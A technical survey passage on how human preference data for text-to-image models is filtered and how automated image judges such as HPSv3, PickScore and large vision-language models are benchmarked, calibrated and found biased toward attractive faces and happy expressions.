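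Xu and colleagues likewise rejected candidates who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. Wu and colleagues left more room for unusual tastes, since a candidate with a poor result could still be hired by explaining their choices well.

Passing a test doesn't guarantee that annotators will pay attention later. The supplement to HPSv3 includes an image pair that 19 people voted on, taking from less than a second to about 22 seconds each.

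Some developers also have people check the finished labels. Xu and colleagues had inspectors look at every annotation and sent invalid ones to someone else. In HPDv2, checkers reviewed at least 10% of the tasks and tested whether the annotator's favourite image was among their own top two. These checks should catch slips and ignored instructions. But when two good images differ only in style, a checker's disagreement doesn't show that the annotator made a mistake.

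### Keeping the pairs on which people agree

HPDv3 relies more heavily on agreement. Ma and colleagues give a threshold of 90% for the dataset and train HPSv3 on pairs with a confidence above 95%. This confidence can differ from the share of votes. In one of their examples, eight of nine annotators (88.9%) agreed, but the pair had a confidence of 98%.

The effect is easier to calculate with a simpler rule. Suppose nine people judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs they all agree on.

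| Share of people who prefer A | Chance that the pair survives | Share of surviving labels that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 97.5% |
| 75% | 7.5% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 38.7% | over 99.9% |

The rule works very well against random slips. If everyone prefers A but each person clicks on the wrong image 20% of the time, the rule keeps the pair in 13% of cases, and the label is then almost never wrong.

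Besides undoing the noise, the rule exaggerates preferences. The surviving labels favour A over B in the ratio $P^9 : (1-P)^9$, so their log-odds are nine times the true ones. For a pair that people prefer 60 to 40, the log-odds grow from 0.41 to 3.65. A judge that fits these labels predicts the verdict of a unanimous panel and will be far too confident about a single person's choice. HPDv3's rule is less strict, but any rule that keeps only clear majorities also exaggerates the differences between scores.

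Agreement filters cover only part of HPSv3's training data. Of about 1.52 million pairs, 41% come from a random sample of Pick-a-Pic (350,000), ImageRewardDB (120,000) and choices by Midjourney users (150,000). Another 250,000 come from HPDv2, where most training labels come from one annotator's ranking. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a filtering model on a hand-picked "golden" set and used it to select suitable HPDv2 pairs. The filtering model has the same architecture as HPSv3, so it may remove the pairs that are hard for this kind of network to classify, including some that people labelled correctly.

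Trained on the full mixture, HPSv3 predicted 76.9% of the choices in HPDv3's test set, while the versions trained on a single older dataset predicted at most 66.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the mixture is also larger and includes images from many of the same generators as the test set.

### Giving doubtful pairs less influence

A developer can also keep a doubtful pair and reduce its effect on training. HPSv3 predicts two numbers for each image, a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and treats the true score as a random draw from the normal distribution they define. To predict a vote, Ma and colleagues average the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores the two images might have:

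$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2\mid\mu_2,\sigma_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

Here $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, while $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two scores. Larger standard deviations pull the prediction toward 50%. If the mean scores differ by 2.20 and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance is about 84%, compared with 90% for fixed scores. If the label then contradicts the prediction, the loss is about 1.8 instead of 2.3, so the disagreement has less effect on the judge.

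This reduces the effect of errors where the network's confidence is low, but it does little about wrong labels with high confidence or features that sway most voters.

### Choosing pairs for Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO trains a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Write $\ell_\theta(x)$ for the generator's error when it predicts the noise in a noisy version of image $x$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the base model's error on the same task. The loss for one pair is

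$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-k\big[(\ell_\theta(x_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x_w))-(\ell_\theta(x_l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x_l))\big]\Big)$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the generator improves on the chosen image, relative to the base model, by more than it does on the rejected one. A flipped label reverses this and pulls the generator toward the worse image.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose a way to pick the most useful pairs, called FiFA. They give each pair an importance score:

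$$s = |r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)| + \alpha\,q(c) + \gamma\log d(c)$$

The first term is the gap between the two images' scores under an existing judge such as PickScore. In the second, $q(c)$ is a language model's rating of the prompt from 0 to 10, which gives lower scores to confusing or harmful requests. In the third, $d(c)$ measures how far the prompt is from similar ones, so unusual prompts score higher. FiFA then keeps the top pairs, usually at most five per prompt.

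Most pairs in the second version of Pick-a-Pic have small gaps. According to Yang and colleagues, the two images in such a pair often differ only in style, so a different annotator might easily have chosen the other image. When the gap is large, one image may lack something the prompt asked for, such as a cat.

FiFA, a method for filtering preference data, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on less than 0.5% of Pick-a-Pic, using under 1% of the GPU time that the full dataset needed. Human annotators preferred the resulting images 17% more than those from the model fine-tuned on the full dataset. Most of the votes in Pick-a-Pic evidently contribute little to this kind of training. But FiFA also changes the mix of prompts, so removing noisy labels may not account for all of the gain.

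Selecting only by score gap lowered the average prompt rating from 6.81 to 5.71 and reduced the variety of words, which is why FiFA needs the other two terms. The first term is an absolute value, so a pair gets the same credit whether the judge strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with the person. The filter therefore removes close calls but can keep obvious mistakes by the person or the judge.

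### Minority tastes and shared mistakes

Suppose 80% of people like glossy images, 20% prefer muted ones, and everyone votes accurately. The raw votes record both preferences. Under the rule that all nine annotators must agree, muted images almost never win in the labels that remain, so a generator trained on the filtered data gets almost no evidence that anyone likes them.

*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) treats minority labels as a problem for training. Its method, Adaptive-DPO, computes each pair's loss under several models, uses these losses to estimate whether the label is a minority one, and adjusts the pair's influence. One experiment creates artificial minority samples by flipping labels, which is a reasonable test of whether the method can find random errors. But someone who consistently prefers muted colours isn't making random errors, and a method that learns to discount flipped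 labels may discount this person's votes too.

Another approach keeps each person's votes together. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most preference pairs. It holds out 50 pairs per user, fits a personal reward to the rest, and tests whether that reward predicts the held-out choices. A vote that most people would disagree with can still be useful evidence about the person who cast it. The experiment is possible because Pick-a-Pic stores anonymous user IDs. However, the experiment covers only the most active users, and it is much harder to separate a person's taste from accidental choices when they have cast only a handful of votes.

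Filtering prompts can also exclude people. Ban and colleagues filtered the prompts for fine-tuning their generator more strictly than the votes for their reward model. They removed prompts that were not in English, were very short, or depended on obscure names. In an early comparison, a generator trained on 10,000 filtered prompts did 3.6 percentage points better in a test with an automated judge than one trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts. The filter seems to have helped by that measure, but the generator wasn't fine-tuned on the kinds of request it removed.

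Filtering by agreement also can't remove a mistake that most annotators share, and it can amplify a slight bias. Suppose an image with a blurred background wins 62% of the votes against an otherwise equal one. Few such pairs survive the rule that all nine annotators must agree, but the blurred image wins about 99% of those that do.

When annotators share a mistake, adding more people from the same group makes the resulting label look more certain. About 89% of HPDv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, so a preference common in that age group could easily pass the filter. So could a preference for attractive faces. To find a shared mistake, a developer needs annotators who don't share it or a question that draws attention to it, such as whether the laptop is to the left of the pizza.

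## How often do judges agree with people?

On one of the hardest recent tests, the best automated judge chose the same image as human experts 74.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the experts agreed with one another 95.3% of the time. PickScore got 58.6% on this test but 79.2% on another. The two tests contain very different pairs of images, so a judge's accuracy means little unless we know how the pairs were chosen.

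### How filters set the difficulty

The harder test is the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a benchmark from Meta. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, took prompts from five existing benchmarks and images from eight generators, including GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They then selected 1,000 pairs in three steps:

1. Nine VLMs compared the images in every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If at least 90% of the 18 verdicts were the same, the researchers dropped the pair.
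2. Three professional annotators rated how well each image followed the prompt and how good it looked, then recorded which one they preferred and by how much. They did not know which generator had made it.
3. The researchers dropped pairs with widely spread ratings, an average near the middle of the scale, or no majority. Across the three tasks built this way, about half the pairs survived.

The VLM filter removes pairs that are easy for judges, so a judge's accuracy falls even though the judge hasn't changed. For example, a judge that is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 80%. If the filter removes 500 pairs and the judge was right on 475 of them, it is right on 325 of the remaining 500, or 65%.

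Hu and colleagues applied the same filter before collecting any human judgments, so it also removes pairs that almost all the VLMs get wrong. MMRB2 is therefore poorly suited to finding mistakes that all nine VLMs share.

The human filter removes pairs that people find hard. People agree on the remaining pairs but judges often don't, so the gap between people and judges is probably wider than it would be on randomly chosen pairs.

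### Results on Multimodal RewardBench 2

Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately. A judge that always picks the first image therefore scores exactly 50%. Kan and colleagues later ran the same test with newer judges, including their own RubricRM.

| Judge | Accuracy, Hu and colleagues | Accuracy, Kan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (CLIP without preference training) | 51.0% | – |
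| ImageReward | 54.0% | – |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% | – |
| PickScore | 58.6% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 67.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | – | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 70.8% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | – | 72.0% |
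| Qwen3.5-397B | – | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 74.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, chance can move a score by about 3 points in either direction, so the order of judges with similar scores means little. The setup also matters, since Qwen3-VL-235B scored 4.6 points higher in the later test on the same pairs. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are identical here and on MMRB2's image-editing pairs, so the later ones may be copies of the earlier ones.

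Training on human preferences helps. HPSv3 is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM that scored only 50.4% when Hu and colleagues used it directly as a judge. But larger general-purpose VLMs given only written instructions did better than HPSv3. Across the four MMRB2 tasks, which also cover image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80%, GPT-5 between 70% and 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 67% and 75%.

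How a judge uses its training labels also matters. Kan and colleagues trained one version of their 9-billion-parameter judge to write rubrics and another to name the winner directly, using the same preference data. The rubric version scored 70.3% and the direct version 66.4%. A final round of reinforcement learning raised the rubric version to 72.0%.

Asking a judge the same question several times helps very little. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine answers and gained about 1 point with GPT and Gemini models, and nothing with Qwen3-VL. A majority vote would remove many random mistakes, so most of these judges' mistakes must recur from one answer to the next.

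For fine-tuning, the most relevant pairs are those in which both images come from the same generator. They account for 57% of MMRB2, and every leading judge did worse on them:

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

Two images from different generators often differ in overall quality, which gives the judge more information for choosing between them. In one same-generator pair, the annotators rejected an image because it showed only five people, which didn't match the prompt. A judge that doesn't count people has to decide such a pair using other features.

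### How high could a judge score?

Hu and colleagues calculated the 95.3% agreement among experts after dropping the contested pairs, so it does not measure how often people agree about images in general. The company that supplied the annotators also had reviewers examine disagreements and correct ratings where they thought it necessary, which probably raised agreement further. People agreed 65% of the time in ImageRewardDB and 78% of the time in HPDv2, which lack most of this filtering.

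The maximum also depends on what the judge has to predict. Suppose again that 78% of people prefer image A in every pair and that they vote independently, so two people agree only about 66% of the time. A judge that always picks A matches a single person's vote 78% of the time. If the label is instead the majority vote of three people, the same judge is right 88% of the time:

$$0.78^3 + 3\cdot 0.78^2\cdot 0.22 \approx 0.88$$

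A judge can predict one person's vote better than another person can just by learning the most common preference. This may be why a judge trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of the choices in that dataset's test set, while people other than the original voters predicted 68.0% of a sample of the dataset's choices. A score of about 70% is close to human performance on Pick-a-Pic but far below it on MMRB2.

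### Why HPSv3 scores 77% on one test and 60% on another

HPSv3 predicted 76.9% of people's choices in the test set of HPDv3, its own dataset, but only 60.2% on MMRB2. Differences between the tests contribute to this gap. HPDv3's filter keeps pairs on which people clearly agree, including many that are easy for judges, while MMRB2's VLM filter removes easy pairs. HPDv3 also includes images from old, weak generators alongside images from much better ones.

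MMRB2 has many pairs in which both images come from the same generator, but this explains only part of the gap between HPSv3's accuracy on MMRB2 and on HPDv3. If HPSv3's accuracy dropped as much on these pairs as Qwen3-VL-32B's does, HPSv3 would score about 67% on the pairs from different generators, still 10 points below its HPDv3 result.

Hu and colleagues suggest that distribution shift also affects many scorers, meaning that the test images differ from their training images. Several scorers were trained on Stable Diffusion images made years before MMRB2. A third benchmark, GenAI-Bench, helps separate the effect of distribution shift from that of difficulty. It dates from 2024 and has about 1,700 comparisons. Kan and colleagues removed the ties and the pairs in which both images were bad, but still found mismatched images and incorrect preference labels. They therefore asked three experts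 to relabel the pairs and made a checked version containing only those on which all three agreed with the original label.

| Judge | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
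| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |

PickScore trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13 points on MMRB2 but leads it by 4 on GenAI-Bench. If the two tests differed only in difficulty, both judges should do better on the easier one. The reversal may occur because PickScore does best on images like those it was trained on.

HPSv3's training data includes images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, so old training images can't fully explain its performance. The instructions to annotators probably matter too. HPDv3's annotators were advised not to consider only the match between text and image, while MMRB2's annotators had to rate each image's faithfulness to the prompt before choosing a winner. A scorer can therefore agree closely with HPDv3's annotators and still lose points on MMRB2.

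Checking GenAI-Bench raised HPSv3's score by 10 points. If random wrong labels explained the whole increase, about 16% of the original labels would have to be wrong, because a judge that is right 81% of the time would then score

$$0.84\cdot 0.81 + 0.16\cdot 0.19 \approx 0.71$$

The real share is probably smaller, because the check also removed pairs where the experts disagreed with each other, and such pairs tend to be difficult even when their labels are reasonable.

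### Good at one quality, poor at another

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) built an earlier benchmark, *MJ-BENCH*, that tests different qualities separately. They mostly used pairs in which one image has a known fault, and had people verify the pairs. For alignment (faithfulness to the prompt), they selected pairs from public datasets where one image gets an object, attribute, action, position or count wrong. For image quality, they blurred an image or used another model to distort a face, hand or other body part. For safety, they covered explicit content in an image, or removed the most toxic words from a prompt and generated images from both versions.

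The table gives each judge's accuracy on the pairs where it picked a winner. The figure in brackets counts ties as errors.

| Judge | Alignment | Safety | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 70.1% (47.3%) | 41.3% (18.8%) | 93.5% (67.3%) |
| PickScore | 64.6% (58.8%) | 42.2% (37.2%) | 89.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageReward | 64.7% (50.9%) | 38.7% (24.9%) | 81.8% (63.5%) |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% (67.2%) | 95.1% (13.1%) | 96.7% (55.7%) |
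| GPT-4o | 62.5% (61.5%) | 100.0% (35.3%) | 98.7% (97.6%) |

HPS-v2.1, a later version of HPSv2, detected blur and distortion very well and did better on alignment than GPT-4o. On safety, it preferred the unsafe image more often than the safe one. It was not trained to penalise unsafe content, and an unsafe image can be attractive or match its prompt well. An average over the three qualities would hide this problem. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned generators on feedback from six judges, including HPS-v2.1, Gemini Ultra and GPT-4o, which tests whether such differences between judges affect the generated images.

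### Ties, order, scales and wording

The figures in brackets can change which judge looks better. On alignment, HPS-v2.1 scores 5.5 points higher than PickScore when ties are excluded, but 11.5 points lower when ties count as errors. Scorers rarely give two images exactly the same score, so Chen and colleagues set a minimum gap and treated anything smaller as a tie. As they raised this minimum, HPS-v2.1's accuracy fell sharply, while PickScore's fell less. They interpret this as lower confidence in HPS-v2.1, but it could also happen if HPS-v2.1's scores span a narrower range.

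Dividing a judge's accuracy with ties counted as errors by its accuracy with ties excluded gives the share of pairs in which it picked a winner. GPT-4o therefore picked a winner in about 35% of the safety pairs and was right every time. That would be useful for checking finished images, but as a reward it would provide no signal for the other 65%. Some entries in MJ-Bench's results don't fit this calculation. Qwen-VL-Chat, for example, has an alignment accuracy of 52.1% with ties counted as errors and 31.6% with ties excluded, which shouldn't be possible if both figures come from the same verdicts.

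When a VLM receives both images at once, their order can affect its choice more than their content does. InternVL-Chat 1.5 picked the better image in 75.8% of the alignment pairs when it came first and in 34.8% when it came second. Swapping the order therefore turned at least 41% of its verdicts from right to wrong. Qwen-VL-Chat had the opposite bias, scoring 31.1% when the better image came first and 73.0% when it came second. Idefics2, a third open VLM, scored a low 32.6% in both orders.

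MMRB2 averages a judge's results over both orders, so a judge can't raise its score by always favouring one position. Any such bias remains in the judge's individual verdicts, so a developer who uses a pairwise judge as a reward model would still need to run it in both orders or randomise the order.

The rating scale can have an equally large effect. InternVL-Chat's alignment accuracy was 27.6% on a scale of 0 to 5, 75.8% on 0 to 10, and 35.3% on 0 to 100. With five verbal grades from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding", it was 73.3%. The 75.8% matches the figure in the order test, so this comparison seems to use only the order that favoured InternVL-Chat. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, from 56% to 64% across all six scales.

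The wording of a judge's instructions can change how often it agrees with people. In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues wrote 100 versions of the same instruction for GPT-4o and tested them on 14,400 pairs from HPSv2's test set. With a randomly chosen version, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.7% of the time. When they drew ten versions and kept the one that did best on 20 labelled pairs, agreement rose to 81.2%.

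### Do judges treat people in the images equally?

MJ-Bench also tests whether a judge's scores depend on a person's demographic group. The images show people who differ in age, race and gender, and for some prompts also in nationality and religion. The judge scores how likely each person is to work in a given occupation or study a given subject. Across 80 occupations and 60 subjects, Chen and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to give everyone the same score, and they measure departures from this in three ways. For $n$ images with scores $s_i$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

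- Accuracy (ACC) is the share of image pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold.
- The normalised dispersion score (NDS) is $1-\sigma/\mu$.
- The Gini-based equality score (GES) is $1-G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|s_i-s_j|}{2n^2\mu}$$

The same gap in scores can look small on NDS and GES but large on ACC. For example, suppose a judge gives two women a score of 6 each as engineers and two men a score of 8 each. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so NDS is 86% and GES is 93%. With a threshold of 1, only two of the six pairs count as equal, so ACC is 33%.

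| Judge | ACC | NDS | GES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 31.0% | 66.5% | 81.1% |
| ImageReward | 40.9% | 73.7% | 85.3% |
| HPS-v2.1 | 55.0% | 77.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 82.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 79.0% | 80.4% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7% | 70.4% | 88.7% |

PickScore's scores varied most between people on all three measures in this group. But a good result doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is fair, because a judge that gave every image the same score would get 100% on every measure. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the highest ACC, performed at chance on the alignment pairs and declared ties in more than half of them.

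NDS and GES also depend on where a scale starts. If the judge in the example added 10 to every score, its NDS would rise from 86% to 94%, although the gap between men and women would stay the same. The two measures are therefore hard to apply to Bradley–Terry scorers, because only the differences between their scores have meaning. None of the three measures shows which groups receive higher scores.

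### Can a developer trust a judge's confidence?

A judge with 75% accuracy would be more useful if its confidence showed which verdicts were likely to be wrong. Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right. In this made-up example, two judges each give 300 verdicts with the same confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct, well-calibrated judge | Correct, overconfident judge |
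|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It groups the verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The overconfident judge has gaps of 5, 15 and 20 points, so its error is 13.3 points.

Slyman and colleagues tried to reduce this error in GPT-4o without access to its weights. They started from a method for language models called the Bayesian prompt ensemble. It asks the same question in several wordings $a$ and takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities:

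$$p(y\mid x) \approx \sum_a w_a\,p(y\mid x,a)$$

Here $x$ is the image pair with its prompt and $y$ is the verdict. If one wording gives image A a 90% chance with weight 0.3, and another gives it 60% with weight 0.7, the combined chance is 69%.

The method sets the weights using a small set of pairs labelled by people. It favours wordings that gave high probabilities to the human choices, but adds an entropy term that spreads weight over several wordings. Under this rule, the best weight for each wording is proportional to the product of the probabilities it gave to the human choices. With 20 labelled pairs, a wording that typically gave the human choice a probability of 80% gets about 14 times the weight of one that gave it 70%. With many more pairs, almost all the weight goes to one wording, which defeats the purpose of using an ensemble.

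Slyman and colleagues added separate weights for different kinds of image. They grouped images by their CLIP vectors and learned weights for each group. In one run, an instruction addressed to a landscape artist got the most weight for pictures of fields, and one addressed to a graphic designer got the most for pictures of space. These are their results with ten wordings and 20 labelled pairs:

| Method | Accuracy on HPSv2 pairs | Calibration error | Average confidence where no preference should exist |
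|---|---|---|---|
| One random wording | 66.7% | 26.0 points | 83.9% |
| Best single wording | 81.2% | 12.7 points | 83.1% |
| Plain average | 80.4% | 14.2 points | 65.6% |
| Bayesian prompt ensemble | 81.0% | 11.4 points | 71.5% |
| Ensemble with image groups | 82.0% | 9.1 points | 70.5% |

The last column uses MJ-Bench's demographic images. Slyman and colleagues paired images of different people with the same caption and argue that an unbiased judge should be 50% confident. Confidence was well above that for all the methods. With the best single wording, the judge was accurate on HPSv2's pairs but still 83% confident here, so choosing a wording for its accuracy did not solve the problem. Some of this confidence could reflect real differences in image quality, which the 50% target ignores.

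Better calibration lets a developer accept the judge's confident verdicts automatically and send the rest to people. The ensemble with image groups had the lowest error whatever share of verdicts was accepted this way. It needs ten judge calls for each pair, which is manageable for an evaluation but takes a lot of compute in fine-tuning.

The weights also depend on the pairs used to fit them. GPT-4o agreed with people on 82.0% of HPSv2's pairs with the best ensemble, but on only 60.3% of MMRB2's with a single instruction. If GPT-4o's confidence stayed at the level that suits HPSv2, that confidence would be about 20 points too high on pairs as difficult as MMRB2's. A developer who plans to rely on a judge's confidence during fine-tuning therefore needs labelled pairs from the generator being trained.

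## Which errors do judges make systematically?

Researchers can find a systematic error by changing one feature of an image and checking whether a judge's score changes too. One such error is a VLM favouring whichever image comes first. The most fully traced example concerns attractive faces, which Mannering and colleagues followed from human raters to preference scorers to generated images.

### Attractive faces and human raters

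Mannering and colleagues analysed answers from 47 people on Prolific, an online survey platform. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some people ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Afterwards, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

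The main test uses only the two real photographs in each set. Neither contains a generator's mistakes, so people judging fidelity had little reason to prefer either one. Under both instructions, people still tended to give the higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive (p < 0.002). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Faces that people found trustworthy also ranked somewhat higher, while familiarity had no clear effect.

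The sample is small, and celebrity portraits cover a narrow range of faces. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking, so putting a face first may have led them to rate it as attractive.

Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard comparing real photographs with AI-generated faces. From each set, they picked one face of each kind according to the participants' attractiveness ratings, and they ran the simulation 10,000 times.

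| Contest | Mean attractiveness, real | Mean attractiveness, AI | Elo, real | Elo, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces, more attractive AI faces | 34.1 | 67.9 | 1438 | 1562 |
| More attractive real faces, less attractive AI faces | 63.5 | 53.7 | 1506 | 1494 |

In the first contest, the AI faces lead by 124 points, which means they win about 67% of the votes. In the second, the real photographs lead by only 12 points, but the attractiveness gap is also smaller (10 points instead of 34). With the fidelity instruction alone, the AI faces still lead by about 3 points in the second contest.

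Mannering and colleagues describe these scenarios as constructed and do not claim that any existing leaderboard is off by 124 points. They chose the faces for their difference in attractiveness, whereas a public leaderboard also includes prompts for landscapes, logos and other subjects. Still, the simulation shows that voters' taste in faces can outweigh the difference between a photograph and a generated image.

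### The same bonus in the scorers

Next, Mannering and colleagues tested the scorers on 16,000 edited faces. They used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as "young" or "wearing lipstick", by four random amounts in 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. The scorers that need a caption were given "a photo of a face". The table shows the correlation between the scores and the strength of the edit, where 1 means that the scores rose in a straight line with edit strength and 0 means no linear trend.

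| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | Not among the top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | Not among the top five | Blond hair (0.37) |

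Of the five scorers trained on human preferences, only ImageReward gave scores that correlated more strongly with other attributes than with attractiveness. The strength of the "attractive" edit accounts for about 41% of the variation in PickScore's scores ($0.64^2$). CLIP and the LAION predictor, an older scorer of visual appeal, served as controls. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both start from CLIP, so the bonus they give for attractiveness probably came from the preference training.

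The generic caption could have exaggerated the effect, because it gives a scorer little to assess besides the face's appearance. So Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, one that named the edited attribute, and a detailed one from a language model. The detailed captions tended to weaken the correlation, but it disappeared only for ImageReward.

More seriously, a network that makes a face more "attractive" may also smooth the skin or sharpen the picture, and a scorer could be responding to that. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data includes real photographs. In two collections with human attractiveness labels, the correlation between scores and labels was 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation, much less than in the edited images. Attractiveness was still the best single predictor of the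 score among CelebA-HQ's attributes. This test again used the generic caption.

ImageReward's bonus may be weaker because its annotators rated several qualities of each image before ranking the images, and their instructions put less weight on personal taste. But ImageReward also differs from the other scorers in its network, images and annotators, so the comparison can't show that the instructions caused the difference.

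### What happens to generated faces

Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1's scores and a face generator on PickScore's. They measured attractiveness with a network trained on human labels, which matched human labels 81% of the time on portraits not used in its training. Average attractiveness rose in both generators during fine-tuning. The faces also became younger and more often female, and the face generator frequently turned non-white faces white.

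The clearest test uses the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ReNO, a method that raises a judge's score by adjusting the generator's starting noise without changing its weights. Before the adjustment, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt well, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of raising HPSv2.1's score, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 gave higher scores to faces that didn't match the prompt, even though it received the prompt at every step.

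In a smaller run with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same method and found related shifts. PickScore sexualised women more than men, and ImageReward turned most Black faces white, despite its weaker attractiveness bonus.

### Subtracting the bonus

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bonus from the scores. They predict each face's attractiveness $A$ and adjust the original score $S$:

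$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

If $\beta_0$ is −2, for example, a face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 loses 1.8 points and one with 0.3 loses 0.6. The method chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|S-\hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other.

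The adjustment was fitted on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested on another 9,000 from each. HPSv3's correlations with attractiveness ranged from 0.09 to 0.35 before the adjustment and from −0.01 to 0.11 after. The results for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS were similar.

The adjustment removes most of the correlation, but this doesn't show that the new scores measure quality better. If a generator happens to draw attractive faces more cleanly, the subtraction also removes credit that those images deserve. A developer would have to switch the adjustment off for prompts that ask for an attractive face. Mannering and colleagues did not fine-tune a generator on the adjusted scores. Because fine-tuning changes the images, the adjustment might need refitting during training.

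Changing how people vote would address the bias earlier. The wording of the instruction made a measurable difference in the ranking study, and Mannering and colleagues suggest testing other wordings and a separate rating for each quality. Participants who took longer also showed less bias, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Prompts for something ugly or sad

Judges' bias towards attractive images extends beyond faces. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on prompts that ask for qualities people usually dislike. A VLM rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to request flaws such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Generators drew one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt, and the judges had to pick the image that fitted the rewritten prompt. A large VLM supplied the correct answers, which agreed closely with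 human checkers' choices.

| Judge | Picked the image that fits the prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP both do well, so the prompts can't be too difficult for the scorers built on them, and the preference training must explain the difference in performance. However, the published figures imply that the deliberately flawed image was the correct answer in nearly every pair, so a judge that always chose the flawed image would also score well.

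A second test avoids some of this problem by changing only a face's expression. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, and asked for the negative emotion in the prompt. HPSv3 usually preferred the happy face anyway. It picked the correct face in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

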